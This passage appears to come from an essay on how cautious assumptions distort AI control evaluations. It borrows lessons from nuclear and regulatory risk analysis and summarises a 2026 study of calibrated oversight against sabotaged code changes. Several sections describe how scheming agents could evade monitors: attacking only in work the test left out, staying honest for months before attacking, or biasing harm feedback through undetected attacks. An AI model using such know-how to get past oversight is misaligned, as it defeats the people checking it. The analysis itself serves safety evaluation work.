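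Errors also may not cancel because they affect different attacks. Suppose the company's agent also does a kind of work that the test left out, on which the monitor has a d′ of only 0.5. With a 5% budget, the monitor flags 13% of attacks in that work. A model that knows this will attack only while doing that work. The testers' strict budget lowered the measured detection rate from 64% to 37%, but 37% is still far above the 13% detection rate for this attacker.

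People may also count the same safety margin several times. The UK Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) warns that analysts sometimes cite one cautious assumption in answer to a series of problems, until the margin is used up. In the example with a d′ of 2, the strict budget provides a margin of 27 points. Imperfect auditors reduce this to 11. If a quarter of the attacks that auditors would recognise also do their damage before anyone reviews them, the company stops only 36% of attacks in time, slightly below the 37% in the test, even though the margin would have covered either problem alone.

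### How caution compounds

When all the assumptions err in the same direction, their errors can multiply. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) made this criticism of US regulators. If analysts multiply five independent factors and set each at twice its expected value, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk. The UK guide gives a similar example in which three factors, each ten times too high, produce a radiation dose 1,000 times the best estimate.

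Analysts often set an uncertain factor at its 95th percentile, which it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If they do this for several independent factors and multiply them, the true product has much less than a 5% chance of exceeding their estimate. In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) applied this to lognormal factors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The lognormal distribution suits quantities that may be several times higher or lower than expected.

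Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms. Suppose there are three factors and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of s. The 95th percentile of each is 1.645s above its middle value, so together the three are 4.935s above. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × s, or 1.732s, because independent errors partly offset one another. The estimate is therefore 4.935/1.732, or 2.85, standard deviations above the middle. For n factors of equal spread,

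percentile of the product = Φ(1.645 × √n)

With three factors, this gives the 99.8th percentile. Analysts who wanted a figure with a one in 20 chance of being too low would instead get one with about a one in 450 chance.

Suppose a company estimates its yearly loss from attacks by multiplying three uncertain factors, and the 95th percentile of each is five times its median:

| Factor | Median | 95th percentile |
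|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 10 | 50 |
| Share that succeed undetected | 2% | 10% |
| Loss from each success | $1 million | $5 million |
| Product of the figures above | $200,000 | $25 million |

The true 95th percentile of the yearly loss is about $3.2 million, so the cautious estimate is nearly eight times too high even for a company that wants to plan for a bad year. The average loss is about $840,000.

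Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of this effect, the percentile that the cautious estimate reaches and the ratio of that estimate to the true value at the intended percentile. In the example, the estimate reaches the 99.8th percentile and the ratio is about 7.7. If the 95th percentile of each factor were only 1.2 times its median, the estimate would still reach the 99.8th percentile, but the ratio would be about 1.3, which would hardly matter. Cullen also examined five published risk analyses and found that compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

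Compounding is weaker when the factors tend to be high together. For example, a more capable model might attack more successfully and also cause more damage each time. If the logarithms of the three factors have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the cautious estimate is at about the 98th percentile. If they are perfectly correlated, it is at the 95th percentile, as the analysts intended.

In a control evaluation, the measured share of attacks that succeed undetected can't exceed 100%. If the true share is 36%, even the most pessimistic test overstates it by less than a factor of three. The assumed attack rate can introduce a much larger error. A company that plans for an attack in every change, when the true rate is one in 10,000, overstates its expected loss by a factor of 10,000. Most of the exaggeration in an estimate of total harm may therefore come from assuming constant attacks rather than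 from the red team's affordances.

### Why uneven caution distorts priorities

If every estimate were too high by the same factor, a company could still use them to compare risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser were more worried about uneven caution. In one of their examples, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but regulators overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, so the regulators restrict B even though A is more dangerous.

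A similar problem arose when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in 1985 to reduce lead in petrol. Critics argued that this might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to levels more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air. It counted only those effects of lead that studies had documented at or near existing levels. Nichols and Zeckhauser think comparing the two estimates might have blocked the rule on lead. The rule went ahead, partly because even the cautious estimate for benzene was fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, whereas the rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year.

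Assuming perfect audits could distort a company's priorities in the same way. Suppose its monitor has a d′ of 2, its budget is 5% and its auditors recognise 75% of the attacks they check, so it catches 48% of all attacks. Doubling the budget would raise the detection rate to about 57%, and so would training the auditors to recognise 90% of the attacks they check. But a test that assumes perfect audits would show a gain of 12 points from the larger budget and none from the training. The company would probably choose the larger budget even if training cost much less.

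Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the expected value, the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. Suppose scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes one per 10,000. The expected risk is about two per 100,000, which is a fifth of the cautious estimate and almost twice the most likely one. If people fear cancer more than other causes of death, regulators should give greater weight to preventing it instead of exaggerating how often it occurs.

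In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration defended cautious estimates against complaints from Congress that risk experts are overcautious. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, however, argues that the EPA's guidelines lead to clean-ups that protect health far more than its own risk criteria require.

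One good argument for caution is that even a "cautious" figure may be too low when uncertainty is extreme. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal risk is more than about 220 times its median, the average is higher than the 95th percentile, because a few very bad possibilities dominate the average. Estimates of catastrophic harm from AI could easily be that uncertain.

Caution also matters when a small error could cause a sudden change. The UK nuclear guide gives the example of a radioactive liquid whose activity is uncertain. At the top of the range, the liquid might heat itself enough to cause accidents that would never happen at its average activity. Similarly, near the deterrence threshold described earlier, evaluators who slightly overestimate the detection rate could expect no attacks when attacks would be constant.

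### How nuclear safety analysis changed

Nuclear engineers originally used cautious assumptions throughout their accident calculations. According to the IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2009), they did so mostly because they had limited computing power and too little data to model complicated physical processes. As data and computer models improved, many countries moved towards "best estimate" analysis, which combines realistic models with an estimate of how uncertain the results are.

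The IAEA's guide explains that cautious inputs can lead an analysis to predict the wrong sequence of events or an unrealistic timescale, or to leave out important physical processes. Cautious inputs don't always produce an upper limit on harm, because a change that makes one part of an accident worse may keep a different, more serious accident from appearing in the analysis.

A control evaluation that assumes constant attacking, in order to represent the worst attacker, could exclude a more dangerous one. Suppose auditors catch 64% of attacks and the company withdraws the agent at the first discovery. An agent that attacks in every change will probably last for only one or two changes. The test would then provide almost no information about a patient agent that works honestly for six months before attacking, by which time the company may have relaxed its checks or given the agent wider access.

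Excessive caution can also create new hazards. The UK guide describes a tank of hot radioactive liquid with four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid its designers expected. The tank became too cold, so operators shut off two of the coils. A later safety review found that an unused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out beyond the shielding when somebody reopened the coil. In another case, engineers overestimated the radiation from nuclear fuel on a ramp and installed a system to keep a door locked while fuel was there. The door opened anyway during a check because the actual radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

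The current edition of the IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2019, lists four approaches:

| Approach | Computer model | Assumptions about which safety systems work | Starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |
| Combined | Realistic | Cautious | Cautious |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Realistic | Cautious | Realistic, with some at their most unfavourable |
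| Realistic | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |

The third approach uses realistic values for most inputs but stays cautious about whether safety systems will work. Testers in control evaluations could similarly assume that the attacker knows the rules, which is hard to rule out, but use measured figures for the company's audit budget and its auditors' accuracy.

The 2009 guide recommends choosing the type of analysis based on the safety margin. If a plant passes easily under cautious assumptions, a simple cautious analysis is enough. If the margin is small, analysts need a best estimate to find out how cautious the calculation is. By the same reasoning, safeguards that easily pass a strict control evaluation may not need a more realistic one, but only if the strict evaluation has no hidden optimistic assumptions, such as perfect audits.

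The UK guide's rule of thumb is to use cautious values for about two factors and averages for the rest. In the earlier estimate of yearly losses, this gives about $8 million, which is less than the $25 million from using three cautious values but still well above the true 95th percentile of $3.2 million. Using one cautious value and two averages gives $2.6 million, which is closer. The right number of cautious values therefore depends on how many factors there are and how uncertain each one is.

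### Changing one setting at a time

Testers can show how much an assumption matters by changing it and recalculating the result. A Finnish nuclear rule quoted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency accepts a conservative analysis only with such sensitivity studies, and a best estimate only with an uncertainty analysis.

The next table starts from a monitor with a d′ of 2, an audit budget of 5% and perfect audits. Each row changes one setting and uses the detection formula for bell-curve scores.

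| Setting changed | Detection rate | Difference from the base case |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 64% | – |
| Budget of 1% | 37% | −27 points |
| Auditors recognise 75% of attacks | 48% | −16 points |
| d′ of 1 | 26% | −38 points |
| d′ of 3 | 91% | +27 points |

These differences are much larger than the statistical error that testers usually report. If the red team makes 200 attacks and the safeguards catch 64% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 71%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, but we also don't know the monitor's d′ against a real attacker. The catch rate would be 26% if d′ were 1 and 91% if it were 3, so running more attacks of the same kind would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

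The table doesn't show what happens when several settings change together. The three reductions add up to 81 points, but the detection rate starts at 64%, so they can't simply be added. With a d′ of 1, a budget of 1% and 75% recognition, the detection rate is 7%. Testers should therefore calculate at least one case in which several things go wrong at once.

The ranking of the settings also depends on how far testers move each one. In the table, auditors look less important than the monitor, but if they recognised only 40% of attacks, the detection rate would fall to 26%, the same as with a d′ of 1. Testers should choose ranges they consider about equally plausible. Otherwise a setting may look unimportant only because they barely changed it.

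### What a curve shows that a single score hides

A curve of the detection rate against the audit budget shows readers the rate at their own company's budget and how quickly it falls if the workload grows and the budget shrinks.

Curves can show that which monitor is better depends on the budget. An example is the choice between the usual monitor, with a d′ of 2, and the one described earlier that gives attacks the same average score but spreads their scores one and a half times as widely.

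| Audit budget | First monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 23% |
| 2.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 64% | 59% |

A test that reports only the detection rate at 5% would rank the first monitor higher, but a large company that can audit only 0.1% of its agents' work should choose the second, which catches over 50% more attacks at that level.

Readers can also use curves to find the point at which the safeguards stop being good enough. Suppose a company needs to catch at least half of all attacks. Assuming perfect audits, it needs a budget of about 2.3% if its monitor has a d′ of 2, or a d′ of at least 1.65 if its budget is 5%. The company may find it easier to judge whether its monitor's d′ will probably stay above 1.65 than to predict the exact value.

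### When a test finds no failures

A test in which no attack succeeds undetected can look like proof that the safeguards work, but a small test can easily miss a serious failure rate. If each attack has a probability p of undetected success, the chance that none succeeds in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

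(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Attacks with no undetected success | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%) |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a red team makes 200 attacks and none succeeds undetected, the true rate of undetected success could still be 1.5%. At that rate, a model that can make 100 attacks without consequences has a 78% chance of at least one undetected success. The chance is only 1.5% if the safeguards catch every attack that doesn't succeed and the company withdraws the model at the first discovery.

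The rule applies to independent attempts. If the 200 attacks are 20 small variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent attempts. The failure rate could then be as high as 26%. The rule also covers only attacks like those in the test, so it sets no limit on how often a more skilled attacker would succeed.

### Weighting results by the kind of model

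A company could estimate how likely its agent is to be of each kind and calculate an average, as Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend for chemicals, instead of planning only for the worst attacker. It would need a separate test result for each kind of agent. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last three columns give the chance of at least one undetected success over the agent's working life.

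| Kind of agent | Probability | Present safeguards | With a cheap extra check | With a better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scheming | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scheming, doesn't know the safeguards | 4% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Scheming, knows the safeguards | 1% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

A test that uses only the worst attacker would favour the better monitor, because the cheap check does nothing against a model that knows about it. But the cheap check does better on the weighted average, because the schemer it stops is four times as likely as the one that knows about it.

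The company doesn't need precise probabilities to make this choice. The cheap check lowers the risk from an uninformed schemer by 15 points, and the better monitor lowers the risk from an informed one by 20. If both schemers would do equal damage, the cheap check is better whenever an uninformed schemer is more than a third likelier than an informed one. But if an informed schemer would do ten times as much damage, the better monitor prevents more expected harm, even with the probabilities in the table.

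The main weakness of this method is that nobody knows how to measure the probabilities. A developer that wants to release a model could assign a tiny probability to the dangerous kinds of agent, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the figure wrong. Worst-case tests leave less room for this, which is one reason Shlegeris gave for preferring them. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing separate results for each kind of agent, so readers can apply their own probabilities.

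### Calibrating caution to a target

A company could also choose an acceptable rate of harm and adjust its caution until it reaches that rate. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system that does this while an agent is working. The agent proposes several actions, one of which must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Weaker models then score each proposal. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

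usefulness − λ × concern

Concern measures how far the weaker models' scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback. The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, the system updates it:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

Harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 10% and η set at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a safe one lowers it by 0.03. Nine safe actions therefore cancel out one harmful action, so λ settles only when about one action in ten is harmful.

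Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three versions of each code change. The most thorough version had a 50% chance of coming from an agent told to plant a security flaw, and the other two were always honest. The quickest version served as the safe fallback. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each version in ten reviews.

| Target for sabotaged changes | Sabotaged changes accepted | Tasks solved |
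|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

In a second experiment, agents played a text adventure game in which they could behave unethically. The violation rate was 10.9% with a 10% target and 6.2% with a 5% target. Overman and Bayati attribute the 6.2% result to the short runs of 100 steps.

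To stay close to its targets, the system gave up much of the agent's usefulness. With a 10% target, it solved about ten more tasks than the fallback did and accepted 29 sabotaged changes. Few companies would make that trade if each flaw could be serious.

The method also needs feedback on whether each action was harmful. In the programming experiment, the researchers knew which changes contained planted flaws, but a company doesn't know this about its own agent's work. If the system counted undetected harmful actions as safe, it would lower λ after each one and become less cautious. Overman and Bayati show that the method tolerates bounded delays and random errors in the feedback, but a hostile agent's successful attacks would bias the feedback in one direction.

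Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. Their mathematical guarantee allows the harm rate to exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the number of actions grows. If that amount is 2 percentage points after 300 actions, it takes six million actions to shrink to one in a million. The system also becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. They therefore recommend also monitoring individual actions for extreme risks.
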